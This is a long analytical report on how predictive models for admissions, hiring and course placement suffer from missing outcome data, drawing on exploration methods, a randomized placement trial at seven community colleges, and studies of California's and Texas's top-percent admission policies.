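The ordinary model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, and the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model's hiring rate was 5 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's, but both were far higher than the recruiters'. These rates are estimates because many of the applicants the models chose had never been interviewed. For those applicants, Li and colleagues used the results of similar applicants who had been. The models could retrain only on people the company had interviewed, so this was not a full test of exploration.

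A company can explore with an interview of an hour or so, but a college has to give up a place for several years to learn whether a student graduates. The college might therefore prefer a method with a firm limit on failures, such as the one Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) propose in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*. Their method separates the kinds of applicants with enough past outcomes from the kinds without, and calculates how many of the second kind the college can accept without exceeding the limit, even if all of them fail. Suppose a college will tolerate failure by 15% of its students, and expects 10% of the 1,000 it admits on good evidence to fail. It can then admit 58 more for exploration, because even if they all failed, there would be 158 failures among 1,058 students, just under 15%.

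The researchers tested the method on census-type data for about 251,000 Californians. They used an income above $50,000 as a proxy for a repaid loan. Each correct acceptance earned 200, and each wrong one lost 500.

| Method | Average revenue per round, in thousands | Wrong acceptances | Gap between Black and white people in the share of good candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited exploration with fairness rules | 74.1 | 15% | 6 points |
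| No exploration, with a fairness rule | 71.1 | 14% | 11 points |
| Kilbertus and colleagues' method | 44.9 | 12% | 9 points |
| Complete outcomes, impossible in practice | 75.7 | 14% | 12 points |

The lender earned far more with limited exploration than with the earlier method, and limited exploration also had the smallest gap. But the lender earned only 4% less with no exploration, well within the variation between runs, so the loop did it little damage in this population. On German credit data, with sex as the protected trait, Keswani and colleagues found almost no difference between limited exploration and none. Exploration seems to be most valuable when past decisions have excluded good candidates whom the existing records can't identify. A randomized trial of course placement at seven community colleges provides some evidence of how often that happens in education.

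### Admitting people partly to learn from them

Many people would object to a college that admits someone as an experiment. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) gives the general objection that it can be repugnant to harm a person today for the possible benefit of hypothetical people later. A doctor does this by knowingly giving a patient the drug that looks worse in order to collect better data. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) treats the ethics of exploration as an unresolved question for the field.

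Kannan and colleagues also give the main reply, which is that refusing to explore can be unfair too. A college that never tests its low estimates keeps rejecting people who would have succeeded. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) makes a similar point about medicine, where always choosing the treatment that looks best may slow learning and leave doctors knowing too little about some patients.

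The objection is weaker for admissions than for medicine, because a student admitted for exploration gets the place they asked for. The harm falls mainly on the applicant who loses that place, and on any student who enrols, struggles and leaves in debt. If the college explores just below the threshold, the displaced applicant has no strong claim to the place, since the college can hardly tell the two applicants apart. When Jinsook Lee and colleagues retrained one admissions model on random resamples of the same data, the result for 31% of applicants depended on the sample. A lottery among such applicants would be about as accurate as the ranking and would also produce useful data on outcomes. It is much harder to justify admitting someone who, on good evidence, has a 10% chance of graduating.

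A college could reduce the harm to the students it admits in this way by offering them extra grants and tutoring. That seems only decent, but the outcome labels would then reflect how such students do with extra help, and the college could not rely on those labels if it later withdrew the help.

The clinical trials paper also warns that some subgroups may bear a disproportionate share of the bad results from exploration. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) treats dividing this burden as a bargain between groups and measures each group's gain against the best it could do by learning alone. In admissions, low-income applicants would probably bear most of the failures, but later low-income applicants would also get most of the benefit.

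A strict rule of merit does not avoid the problem. *Fairness in Learning* (2016) proves that learning is always slower when a decision-maker must never favor a weaker candidate over a stronger one. The best final policy would satisfy this rule, but a college that does not yet know who is stronger has to treat candidates alike until it has enough evidence to tell them apart.

### When the loop weakens

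The college with 20 students had the worst conditions for a model to learn in, because it used a fixed threshold, had no outside information, and based its estimate only on the applicant's school. Most colleges have at least some protection from these conditions.

Random variation in admissions decisions can provide outcome data on applicants who would usually be rejected. Some readers are more lenient than others and may admit an applicant whose record usually leads to rejection. The company that Li and colleagues studied assigned applicants to screeners at random, and the researchers used differences in the screeners' leniency to see how borderline candidates fared. Among these candidates, those whom the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. An admissions threshold that changes from year to year with the number of applicants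 also provides such data, but only for applicants close to the threshold. A college that replaces many readers with one model loses much of this variation, and may not realize that it was useful.

Data from other colleges can help too. Suppose 30 of the applicants whom the college rejected went to a similar college and 20 of them graduated. With those records, the first college would have data on 50 students, 31 of whom graduated. Its estimated graduation rate for the group would be 62%, and it would start admitting these applicants again. The other college may be easier or offer more support, so its graduation rate is an imperfect guide to how the students would have done at the first. This approach also depends on colleges making different mistakes. If they all bought the same model, they would tend to reject the same people, and no college would have data on whether those people graduate.

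The loop also weakens when a model can apply patterns from one group to another. Keswani and colleagues give the example of two loan applicants from different groups who both have very high credit scores. A lender with data on only one group can still reasonably expect both to repay. Similarly, a college that has never admitted anyone from a certain school may still know that students with strong mathematics grades tend to do well.

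Kannan and colleagues worked out when small random variation in candidates' inputs makes deliberate exploration unnecessary. They studied a learner that always picks the candidate who looks best and retrains on the result. If one linear formula holds for everyone, this variation is enough for the learner's average loss per decision to shrink toward zero, even if it starts with no data. If each group has its own formula, the learner needs some initial cases from every group. Without enough of them, in some situations it has a constant chance of going wrong and never recovering. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) report that with sufficiently varied data, a learner that never explores does almost as well as the best alternative, and the harm that a majority's presence can do to a minority nearly disappears.

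The variation has to exist among the admitted students. In the counterexample by Valdrighi and colleagues, everyone admitted has x = 1, so there is no variation, and sharing a formula between the two kinds of school makes the result worse. A shared formula also has to be roughly true of both groups, and it was not in the national survey data that Kleinberg and colleagues used. Separate formulas would fix that, but each would have to be fitted to its own group's records, so a college would first have to admit enough low-income applicants with varied enough records.

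## A randomized trial of placement algorithms at seven community colleges

Starting in 2016, researchers in New York State randomly assigned 12,526 first-year students at seven community colleges to one of two selection rules. This let them observe some of the outcomes that selection usually hides. Peter Bergman, Elizabeth Kopko and Julio Rodríguez describe the trial in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, which they revised in December 2024.

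The colleges had already admitted all of these students, since they take anyone with a high school diploma or equivalent. The trial concerned whether students were placed in remedial or college-level courses in math and English. Remedial courses cost tuition but earn no credit toward a degree, and students usually have to finish them before they can start the college-level course. Students with low scores therefore have to spend extra time and money.

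### How the colleges built the algorithm

Before the trial, most of the colleges placed students with ACCUPLACER, a computerized test from the College Board. Students who scored above a cutoff went into the college-level course. At six of the seven colleges, the algorithm combined test scores with high school grades and other information, such as the type of diploma and the years since graduation. The seventh college's algorithm did not use test scores.

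The researchers fitted a separate formula for each college and subject. In simplified form, it was

chance of a C or better = a + b × (high school average) + c × (test score) + other terms

The outcome label was a grade of C or better in the first college-level course. In one typical math formula, a high school average ten points higher, on a 100-point scale, raised the predicted chance of earning that grade by about 30 percentage points. For the same increase, a student would have needed roughly 75 more points on the algebra test, which is scored from 20 to 120.

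The training data had the selective labels problem. The researchers could use only past students who took the college-level course without a remedial course first because their test scores qualified them under the old system, so the formulas had to extrapolate to everyone else. Even among the students in the data, prediction was weak. Test scores explained roughly 10% of the variation in who passed math and less than 1% in English, and high school grades typically added another 10% in each subject.

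About 37% of the students in the trial had no high school average on record. Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, warn that relying on official transcripts could disadvantage older and immigrant students. But the typical math formula seems to have treated a missing average about the same as an average of 86, which was above the trial mean of 78. This may be another effect of the selected training data, in which the students without grades had test scores that were good enough.

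The faculty at each college then chose a cut point, the lowest predicted chance of passing at which a student could enter the college-level course. The researchers gave them spreadsheets showing how many students each cut point would let in and how many of those would pass. In one hypothetical spreadsheet, the existing test placed 40% of students in college-level English, and 60% of them passed. A cut point of 45% would let in 75% of students, and 60% of them would still pass. Faculty chose cut points that would keep pass rates steady. Kopko and colleagues list cut points from 26% to 73% in math and from 45% to 67% in English.

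A college that holds its pass rate steady can place the most additional students in college-level courses when the old test is a poor predictor of passing. If English scores are almost unrelated to passing, students below the cut score are nearly as likely to pass as those above it, so the college can place many of them in college-level English without lowering its pass rate.

### What changed for students

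The researchers randomly assigned 6,393 students to placement by the algorithm and 6,133 to placement by the test. Neither the students nor their instructors knew who was in which group, but the researchers could work out where each method would place every student.

The algorithm placed 15% of the students assigned to it in a higher math course than the test would have, and 49% in a higher English course. It placed 8% in a lower math course and 6% in a lower English course. These percentages do not measure growth in college-level enrollment. The table shows first-term results, with changes in percentage points.

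| | Math, test group | Change with algorithm | English, test group | Change with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed in the college-level course | 37.6% | +6.6 | 49.2% | +32.2 |
| Enrolled in it | 28.0% | +2.6 | 47.1% | +13.6 |
| Passed it | 15.5% | +1.9 | 29.2% | +7.0 |

Enrolment rose less than placement because many students did not take the course in their first term. The pass rate across all college-level courses was similar in both groups, with the test group earning 64% of the credits it attempted and the algorithm group 63%. In first-term English, the table implies that the pass rate fell slightly, from 62% of enrolled students to 60%. Only about half of the additional English students passed, which is unsurprising for students near the placement cutoff.

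Students in the algorithm group attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits than those in the test group, who averaged 3.5. They earned 0.56 more college credits on a base of 16.8, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Among students who took placement tests in both subjects, the gain was 1.3 credits, which is less likely to be due to chance. The average student saved about $150 in tuition and fees, while the new system cost the colleges about $140 more per student than the test, mostly for setup.

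The cases where the two rules gave different placements are the best evidence of which rule predicted better. The table gives the share of attempted credits that students earned in the college-level course.

| Who would have let the student in | Math, first term | English, first term | Math, all terms | English, all terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the algorithm | 61% | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| Only the test | 44% | 50% | 40% | 41% |

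The algorithm's choices were better by 10 to 17 percentage points. But students the algorithm would have kept out still earned 44% of their first-term math credits and 50% of their English credits, so many of them were probably false negatives.

Most of the early gains faded. Kopko and colleagues followed nearly the same students for nine terms. By the end, 53% of the algorithm group had completed college-level English with at least a C, compared with 51% of the test group. In math, the difference in completion was no longer significant after the first term.

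The random assignment seems sound. Barnett, Kopko and colleagues reported three-term results in *Who Should Take College-Level Courses* (2020), and a federal review of that report by the What Works Clearinghouse, also titled *Who Should Take College-Level Courses* (2021), concluded that the study met its standards without reservations. However, Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez (*Using Predictive Analytics to Track Students*, 2021) registered the trial only after students had gone through it. They could therefore choose which outcomes and groups to analyze after seeing data, which is a reason to be more cautious about the finer comparisons than about the main results.

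### Income and race

The researchers used Pell grants, federal aid for students with financial need, as a proxy for low income. The algorithm did not use income, race or sex as inputs.

| | College-level math, test group | Change with algorithm | College-level English, test group | Change with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell recipients | 33.1% | +5.6 | 48.0% | +28.9 |
| Other students | 41.1% | +7.8 | 50.0% | +35.1 |
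| Black students | 28.7% | +5.4 | 37.4% | +38.5 |
| Hispanic students | 41.8% | +3.6 | 50.5% | +30.9 |
| White students | 40.0% | +10.7 | 54.0% | +29.7 |

Every group in the table gained, but Pell recipients gained less than other students in both subjects. In English, the gap between them grew from 2 percentage points under the test to about 8 under the algorithm. The researchers do not list this among the four differences between groups that stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Judging by the published standard errors, it looks about as clear as some of those four, and it is hard to see why it is not on their list.

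Low-income students did better on other measures. Pell recipients attempted 0.83 fewer remedial credits, compared with 0.52 fewer for other students, and this difference held after the correction. They also earned 1.3 more college credits, while other students earned no more than before. Kopko and colleagues caution that Pell status is known only for students who enrolled, which could bias all of these comparisons.

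The gap between Black and white students in college-level English fell from 17 points to 8. In math, the gain for Hispanic students was about a third of the gain for white students. The test had placed slightly more Hispanic than white students in college-level math, and the algorithm reversed that order. The researchers do not explain why, but it is possibly because white and Hispanic students mostly attended different colleges, each with its own formula and cut point. Women gained 14 points in math, while men gained almost nothing.

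After three terms, Barnett and colleagues found that the algorithm raised completion of college-level English by 4.5 points among Pell recipients and 3 points among other students. Over nine terms, Kopko and colleagues found no evidence that completion gaps between income, racial or gender groups had narrowed or widened.

### Students who would do equally well

Ordinary placement records show college-level results only for students above the cutoff. This trial randomly assigned students to placement by either a test or an algorithm, each with its own cutoff. About half of the students whom only the algorithm would place in the college-level course went straight into it, and their results are a fair estimate of how the other half would have done. The same is true of students whom only the test would place there. The trial provided no college-level results for students whom both rules would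 keep out.

At most of the colleges, that was still a large group. But at one college, at least one of the rules would have let in 99% of the 905 students eligible for placement in English and 93% of the 1,679 in math. The researchers used this college to compare students from different groups who would have done equally well in the course.

They define disparate impact as a gap in placement between such students, which is narrower than a gap in overall rejection rates. If μ is the share of all students who would pass, the measure is

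Δ = μ × (gap among students who would pass) + (1 − μ) × (gap among students who would not pass)

Each gap is the share of one group placed in the college-level course minus the other group's share. For the few students with hidden outcomes, the researchers calculated Δ twice, assuming first that all of them would pass and then that none would. The results are in percentage points, and a positive number favors the group named first.

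| | Test, math | Algorithm, math | Test, English | Algorithm, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black students | 15 to 19 | 6 to 7 | 21 | less than 1 |
| White and Hispanic students | 14 to 15 | 1 to 2 | 13 | 0 |
| Men and women | 13 to 14 | 2 | −3 | less than 1 |

When the placement test was used, Black students were at least 15 percentage points less likely to enter college-level math than white students who would have done equally well. The total gap between the two groups was 18 points, so differences in who would pass explain at most 3 points of it. The algorithm cut the rest of the gap by more than half but did not eliminate it.

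The near-zero gaps in English are less impressive. The estimated gap between white and Hispanic students is exactly zero, with no sampling error, almost certainly because the algorithm let in every student in both groups. A selective college cannot eliminate gaps this way because it cannot admit everyone.

A large Δ also does not prove that the scores were inaccurate. The invented college in the first section had perfectly calibrated scores for both income groups. Among applicants who would graduate, it admitted 64% of the higher-income group and 40% of the low-income group. Among those who would not graduate, it admitted 16% of the higher-income group and 7% of the low-income group. Its Δ is 16 points, about the same as the gap between Black and white students under the math test.

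The researchers did not calculate Δ by income. The single college they studied may also be unusual. Its test placed Hispanic students in college-level math at a rate 16 percentage points lower than white students, while across all seven colleges Hispanic students were placed there at a slightly higher rate than white students.

### The measured cost of missing outcomes

The researchers used the same college to measure how much the selective labels problem harms a model's predictions. They compared two models that used age, high school average, diploma type and test scores to predict who would pass. The restricted model learned only from students the test would have let in, whose results a college would normally have. The full model also learned from students the test would have kept out.

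To test the models, the researchers sorted the students at random into five parts, trained each model on four and checked it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the check. They measured the mean squared error, the average of

(outcome − predicted chance)²

where the outcome is 1 for a student who passed and 0 for one who did not. A student with a predicted chance of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the total by passing and 0.64 by failing.

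| | English | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the full model | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Error of the restricted model | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Correlation between the two models' predictions | 0.22 | 0.94 |

The missing outcomes made almost no difference in math, but in English they raised the error by 70%, which the researchers describe as nearly double. The two English models' predictions also had little in common. Giving every student a 50% chance would produce an error of 0.25. The restricted English model did much worse than that, and the full model did only slightly better.

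The researchers do not explain why the two subjects differ so much, but the models' weights on grades may help explain it. In English, each extra point of high school average raised the predicted chance of passing by 2.1 percentage points less among students whom the test would have let in than among the others. That is a big difference, since each point added 2.4 percentage points in a typical English formula from the trial. A model trained only on high scorers would give grades little weight, and so would predict poorly for low scorers, for whom grades matter a good deal. In math, the weights on grades did not differ significantly between the two groups. It is unclear why grades are so much more informative about low scorers in English.

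Sample size may partly explain the result. The restricted model was trained on fewer students, and the researchers did not compare it with a model trained on an equally small random sample. Because the English test predicts almost nothing, a small sample could easily produce erratic weights.

The paper also does not make clear how the researchers recorded some students' outcomes. The English analysis includes 903 of the college's 905 students, but some students whom only one rule would have let into college-level English must have started in remedial English because they were randomly assigned to the other rule. If the researchers counted these students as not passing, the restricted model would look worse than it was, particularly in English, where the rules disagreed more than twice as often across the seven colleges. The same uncertainty applies to the estimates of Δ.

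The English result is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the trial. The placement formulas were fitted only to data from students whom the old system let in, yet the students they added in English did better than those whom only the test would have chosen. Larger samples may have helped, since one typical English formula drew on 3,786 past students. Or the formulas may have misjudged students' exact chances but still been accurate enough to put them on the right side of a cut point.

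The most important unknown for low-income applicants is whether the errors were underestimates or overestimates, because only underestimates keep students out. Squared error does not distinguish between the two, and the researchers do not report the direction of the errors or how they differed by income or race.

### From course placement to selective admission

Most of the benefit in the trial came from letting more students into college-level courses. A college with a fixed number of places cannot expand admission in the same way. *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) combined the New York data with data from a trial at five colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin, covering 29,999 students in total. Students whom the new systems moved up were about 8 percentage points more likely to complete the college-level course within nine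 semesters and earned about two more credits.

Students whom the algorithm moved down in English were 7 points less likely to complete the college-level course and 5 points less likely to earn a credential or transfer to a four-year college. Only the New York colleges moved anyone down. If better prediction explained the gains among students moved up, those moved down should have benefited too. The algorithm correctly predicted that they had weaker prospects than the students it moved up, but the remedial course did not help them. Kopko and colleagues found that only 71% of them ever enrolled in college-level English, compared with 83% of similar students whom the test had let in.

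Better prediction matters more when places are scarce. In the trial, letting one student into a college-level course did not require keeping another out. Suppose instead that a college moves 100 places from students who qualify only by the test to students who qualify only by the algorithm. At the trial's pass rates for English over all terms, about 53 students would pass instead of 41, but the 100 who lose their places would include about 41 who would have passed.

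Placing students by likely success also differs from placing them by benefit. Using the students on whom the two rules disagreed, the researchers estimated that only 10% of students in math and 6% in English would earn more credits by starting in a remedial course. Pell recipients made up 52% of the English group that would benefit, compared with 45% of everyone else. An algorithm that placed students by benefit would therefore send very few students to remedial English, but it would send low-income students there somewhat more often than others.

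The selective labels problem is probably worse in admissions than in this trial. The old placement system selected students mainly by test scores, which were in the data, so a model with the right form could in principle have corrected for the selection. Admissions readers also respond to essays, letters and interviews that may not be in a model's data, so admitted low-income students may differ from rejected ones with the same grades and scores. The finding that missing outcomes did little harm in math therefore gives a selective college only weak reassurance.

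These colleges also had two advantages that a selective college lacks. They could see within one term whether a student passed, and students who started in remedial courses could still take the college-level course later.

Such a college could still use the design for its marginal applicants. It could build two rankings, admit everyone who ranks high enough on both, and choose at random which ranking to use for the remaining places. This form of exploration would need no extra places, and it would show which ranking works better when the two disagree. The college would learn nothing about applicants who rank too low on both, and many low-income applicants might be among them if both rankings were trained on the same past admissions.

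## California and Texas: how students who would have been rejected fared

Selective colleges seldom admit students at random, but a sudden change in admission rules can provide similar evidence. When a college starts to guarantee places to the best students at every high school, it admits some it would have rejected a year earlier because of their test scores, and it can then see how they do. Statewide records can also show what happens to similar students who still don't get a place and go elsewhere. Texas made such a change in 1998 and California in 2001.

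### Benefit and predicted success

The new records can help to show whether admission helped a student, and whether the student did better than a model would have predicted. The answers can differ. Suppose a model gives some applicants a 65% chance of graduating from a selective college, and 65% of them do graduate when the college admits them. If only 50% would have graduated from the colleges they would otherwise have attended, then

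benefit of admission = 65% − 50% = 15 percentage points

prediction error = 65% − 65% = 0

The forecast is correct, but a college with a threshold of 0.7 would reject applicants who stood to gain a great deal from attending. A model trained to predict graduation can't account for this benefit, because its label is only whether students at the college graduated. Retraining it on better data would improve its forecasts, but it still couldn't account for the benefit.

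### The top 4% of each high school in California

From 2001 to 2011, under a policy called Eligibility in the Local Context, the University of California (UC) guaranteed anyone with grades in the top 4% of their high school class a place at one of its campuses, though not at a particular one. In a December 2022 UC brief, *What is the value of a UC degree for disadvantaged students?*, Bleemer found that San Diego, Davis, Irvine and Santa Barbara gave eligible applicants a large admissions advantage. Berkeley and Los Angeles gave them little or none, and the three least selective campuses already admitted nearly everyone with such high grades.

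Bleemer compared applicants just above the 4% line with those just below it. One better grade in one course could have moved a student across the line, and the two groups had similar family backgrounds and the same average SAT scores. But among applicants from the quarter of high schools with the lowest SAT scores, Irvine admitted about half of those just below the line and about 90% of those who reached it.

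Even so, only a minority of these students went to a different college because of the policy. Among applicants from the lower-scoring half of high schools, 32% of those just below the line enrolled at one of the four campuses, compared with 43% of those just above it. About half of the students who switched would otherwise have gone to California State University, a less selective public system, and most of the others to a less selective UC campus or a community college. To find the effect on the students who switched, Bleemer divided each difference in outcomes across the line by the share who switched.

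By this calculation, attending one of the four campuses made these students 18 percentage points more likely to earn a degree within five years. That figure appears with the brief's table of results, but the summary gives 20 percentage points and the introduction describes a rise from 50% to 65%. The students' wages at ages 28 and 29 were about $20,000 a year higher.

In an earlier version of the study, *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity*, Bleemer (2021) estimated gains of 30 points in degrees and up to $25,000 in annual wages between ages 25 and 27. The degree estimate later fell to 18 points, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact size of the effect, but both versions show a large benefit. UC employed Bleemer while he did the research, and it has an interest in showing that its degrees are valuable.

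About 600 students a year enrolled at the four campuses only because of the policy, according to Bleemer's model of applications and admissions. Two-thirds came from families with incomes below the state median. These students' SAT scores averaged about 150 points lower than those of other students on those campuses, but their high school grades were similar.

The policy raised the total number of low-income students by only about 100 a year, because the campuses had limited places. If 400 of the 600 were low-income, the policy must have displaced about 300 other low-income students. A rule can therefore greatly help the low-income students it admits while hardly changing the make-up of the class.

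### Did the California students do better than predicted?

A model based on test scores would have ranked these students low, since their SAT scores were at the 14th percentile for the four campuses. It is less clear whether the model would have underrated them. Their college grades were at about the 20th percentile, which the 2022 brief describes as roughly what their SAT scores would suggest. *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (Bleemer, 2024), a later version of the 2021 paper, concludes instead that they "overperformed in their college grades".

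Comparing the students' percentiles for scores and grades overstates how well they did, because prediction formulas pull low scorers' expected grades toward the average. If the correlation between scores and grades were 0.4 (an invented figure), a model would predict grades at about the 33rd percentile for students whose scores were at the 14th. Their grades, at the 20th percentile, would then be lower than predicted, which would fit the over-prediction of disadvantaged students' grades in the national studies described earlier. Opportunity Insights, a research group that studies economic mobility, likewise reports that disadvantaged students do not outperform others with similar test scores.

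The graduation figures are also hard to interpret. In the 2021 paper, 75% of the students admitted because of the policy graduated, close to the 77% average for the four campuses, which would be impressive for students with such low scores. But the brief's introduction gives 65%. If that figure is correct, their graduation rate was about 11 points below the campus average, as a test-based model might have predicted.

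The evidence that these students benefited from admission is much stronger than the evidence that they did better than a model would have predicted. Their high school grades were excellent, so a model that included grades would have made a different forecast from one that used only test scores.

### The Top Ten Percent rule in Texas

In 1997 Texas passed a law that guaranteed students in the top tenth of their high school class admission to any of its public universities, starting with those who graduated in 1998. The law mattered most at the University of Texas at Austin, the most selective campus, which had previously weighed class rank along with test scores and other evidence. By 2003, 70% of its first-year students from Texas high schools had entered under the rule, though many of them would have been admitted without it.

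Because places at Austin were limited, the rule also kept some students out. Black, Denning and Rothstein (2020), in *Winners and Losers?*, studied both the students who gained access and those who lost it. The first group were near the top of their class at schools that had sent few students to Austin. The second were good students outside the top tenth at schools that had sent many.

Texas had no record of class rank from before the law, so the researchers could not compare students on either side of the 10% line. They used later records to train a random forest that predicted whether a student was in the top tenth of the class, based on test scores, courses, absences and other information. They applied it to everyone who finished school from 1996 to 2002. They then measured how each group's results changed after the law and subtracted the change among fairly strong students whom the law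 had hardly affected. The table shows the remaining change in percentage points.

| | Students who gained access | Students who lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at Austin | +5.3 | −3.7 |
| Enrolled at any public four-year college in Texas | +6.6 | −0.6 |
| Graduated from Austin within six years | +3.9 | −2.1 |
| Graduated from any public college in Texas within six years | +3.7 | −0.1 |

These are averages over whole groups, including many students whose choice of college did not change, so the effect on the students who did switch must have been larger.

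Admission seems to have helped the students who gained access, though the gain in degrees is more convincing than the gain in earnings. Nine to eleven years after high school, their earnings were about 5.5% higher by one measure, but another measure showed no clear gain. The difference had disappeared by years thirteen to fifteen.

The students who lost access mostly went to less selective colleges and graduated at about the same rate as before. Black and colleagues suggest that students from richer schools have more family support and depend less on what a college provides. If so, moving places to students with less prior advantage increases the total benefit. But the estimate for this group is imprecise. The data are consistent with a fall in graduation of up to about 1.3 points, which would mean roughly a third of the displaced students lost a degree.

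The table's figures also suggest that about 74% of the students whom the rule brought to Austin graduated there (3.9 divided by 5.3), close to the university's average of 75%. Only about 57% of the students whom it displaced would have graduated from Austin.

However, the students who gained access also had higher test scores, averaging between the 85th and 89th percentiles on the state's tests, depending on the subject, compared with the 75th to 80th for those who lost access. A model based on those tests would have ranked them higher too. The researchers identified top students mainly by their test scores, so they could not pick out students with high grades and low scores, whom a test-based model would be most likely to underrate. The study therefore provides good evidence about the benefit of admission but little about errors in test-based predictions.

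Many of the newcomers might not have been rejected under the old system, because they would never have applied. The law required every high school to post a sign explaining the guarantee, and the parents of qualifying students got a letter. Black and colleagues attribute much of the change in enrolment to students who applied once they knew they would get in. A better model would not have helped these students unless they had known about it and applied.

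### Applicants near the cutoff at Texas universities

In *Marginal Returns to Public Universities*, Mountjoy (2025) studied applicants with much weaker records. He used admission records from all 35 public universities in Texas for students who finished high school from 2004 to 2014, and compared applicants just above and just below each university's SAT or ACT cutoff. He left out students with a Top Ten Percent guarantee, whose scores did not affect their admission. He also left out the cutoffs at Austin, which judged applications as a whole.

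Many universities admitted people with scores well below the minimum they advertised, so Mountjoy looked for the actual cutoffs by testing each possible score and finding where admissions and enrolment jumped most. Many of the SAT cutoffs were round numbers such as 800 or 900. The marginal applicants typically scored 100 to 200 points below the average student at the university.

Reaching the cutoff made an applicant 15 percentage points more likely to enrol at that university and 1.8 points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree within ten years. As in California, the effect on those whose enrolment changed is one difference divided by the other:

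effect on degrees = 1.8 / 0.15 = 12 percentage points

Admission raised their chance of a degree from about 41% to 53%. Eight to twelve years after applying, they earned about 8% more than similar applicants who missed the cutoff. Grants covered nearly all of their extra tuition, but they borrowed about $5,300 more.

About 65% of all students at the universities these applicants entered earned a degree, 12 percentage points more than among the marginal applicants. A model that scored marginal applicants below their classmates would have been right, but rejection would still have lowered their chance of earning a degree by 12 percentage points. Mountjoy does not test whether SAT or ACT scores underrated these applicants.

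The benefit of admission depended heavily on where an applicant could otherwise go. About half would have started at another four-year college, and most of the rest at a community college. In Texas, admission raised the chance of a degree by 20 to 25 percentage points for applicants with no offer from another public university in the state, compared with 4 to 7 points for those who had or would have obtained such an offer. If several universities used similar models, more applicants would have no other offer.

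Differences between colleges may also explain why the wage gains were larger in California. Mountjoy notes that spending per student was about $30,000 higher at the UC campuses than at the colleges the California students would otherwise have attended. In Texas the difference was about $3,000.

### Smaller gains for low-income students

Mountjoy counted applicants as low-income if they had qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches. Admission made them 9.7 percentage points more likely to earn a degree, compared with 13.5 points for other students, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference in earnings gains was clearer. Eight to twelve years after applying, the low-income students had no detectable gain, while the others earned substantially more than similar students who had missed the cutoff.

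Both groups moved to colleges that spent more and had classmates with higher test scores, and the increases were similar, so college quality doesn't readily explain the gap. The low-income students took more courses but earned fewer degrees, and those who graduated tended to have studied lower-paying subjects. They were also more likely to attend graduate school, which delays full-time earnings. Their earnings were still rising relative to those of rejected applicants at the end of the period, so a benefit may appear later.

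This is almost the reverse of the Danish result, where low-income students just above a cutoff gained earnings but not degrees. A college trying to admit the applicants who would benefit most would reach different conclusions depending on which outcome it measured and when.

The two Texas studies also seem to disagree about low-income students. Black and colleagues found that low-income students who gained access to Austin benefited about as much as other students, or slightly more. But those students were near the top of their high school class, while Mountjoy's were near the bottom of the range that universities would accept. Low-income students with strong records may be able to make full use of a selective college, while those with weaker records may need more help than admission alone.

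### The mismatch argument

Some critics of policies like these argue that selective colleges harm weaker applicants by admitting them. In their view, a student with much lower test scores than most classmates may find that courses move too fast, get poor grades, and give up a demanding subject or leave without a degree. The same student might have done well at a college that taught at a slower pace. Bleemer's 2021 paper quotes a warning from 1998 that many students admitted under such a policy would "simply flunk out".

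Poor grades at a selective college are weak evidence of mismatch, because the student might have done no better elsewhere. A better test is to compare the student with similar students at less selective colleges, as all three studies do. None found that admission reduced graduation or earnings on average. The California results are the hardest to reconcile with the mismatch argument, because the students' SAT scores and college grades were both far below average, yet they gained degrees and higher wages.

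The evidence for mismatch is stronger in science subjects. Black and colleagues report that Arcidiacono, Aucejo and Hotz found in 2016 that marginally admitted students in California were less likely to graduate in science. Bleemer's 2021 paper also found that eligible applicants were somewhat less likely to earn STEM degrees. In Texas, the students who gained access to Austin earned slightly fewer STEM degrees, although that could be chance, and all of the extra degrees in Mountjoy's study were in other subjects. A selective college could plausibly discourage some students from science while making them more likely to earn a degree in some subject.

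Some students may also be harmed even when the average effect is a gain. Mountjoy's 12-point increase could mean that 12 of every 100 students gained a degree and none lost one, or that 20 gained one and 8 lost one. The comparison cannot distinguish these cases. Nearly half of the marginal students he studied had no bachelor's degree ten years after applying, and some of them had presumably taken on debt they would have avoided at a community college.

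A more moderate version of the argument is that low-scoring students benefit, but less than the high-scoring students they displace. Bleemer tested this in 2021 by comparing the benefit of a selective campus across applicants of different overall strength, as inferred from UC's admissions decisions. Stronger applicants did better wherever they went, but they gained no more from a selective campus than weaker ones, and possibly less. This evidence is weaker than the comparison at the 4% line because it assumes that the recorded information captures the important differences between students who chose different colleges.

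The argument therefore doesn't justify rejecting low-scoring applicants in general for their own good, but it is some reason for a college to check whether the students it admits can stay in the subjects they came to study.

### How far the results apply to other rejected applicants

Most rejected low-income applicants are unlike the students in the California study. Students near the 4% line had better grades than about 95% of their classmates. That probably takes persistence and good study habits, which are useful in college and which an SAT score may not capture. The results are weak evidence about low-income applicants who have average grades, or who rank in the middle of their class at a demanding school.

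The Texas study of the Top Ten Percent rule has a similar limit, and fewer than a fifth of the students who gained access were from low-income families. It mainly covers strong students at schools that had sent few people to Austin. The applicants Mountjoy studied are more typical of those universities reject, but his results apply only near the cutoffs. He warns that the benefits could shrink if universities admitted many students with weaker preparation.

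This limit would also affect a model retrained on the new records. Suppose 70% of low-scoring students at the top of their class would graduate, but only 45% of other low-scoring students would. If a college admits only the first group, a model that uses test scores but not class rank will predict a 70% chance of graduating for all low scorers, which is too high for the second group. A model that includes class rank can avoid this mistake, but it still has no data on low-scoring students who are not at the top of their class.

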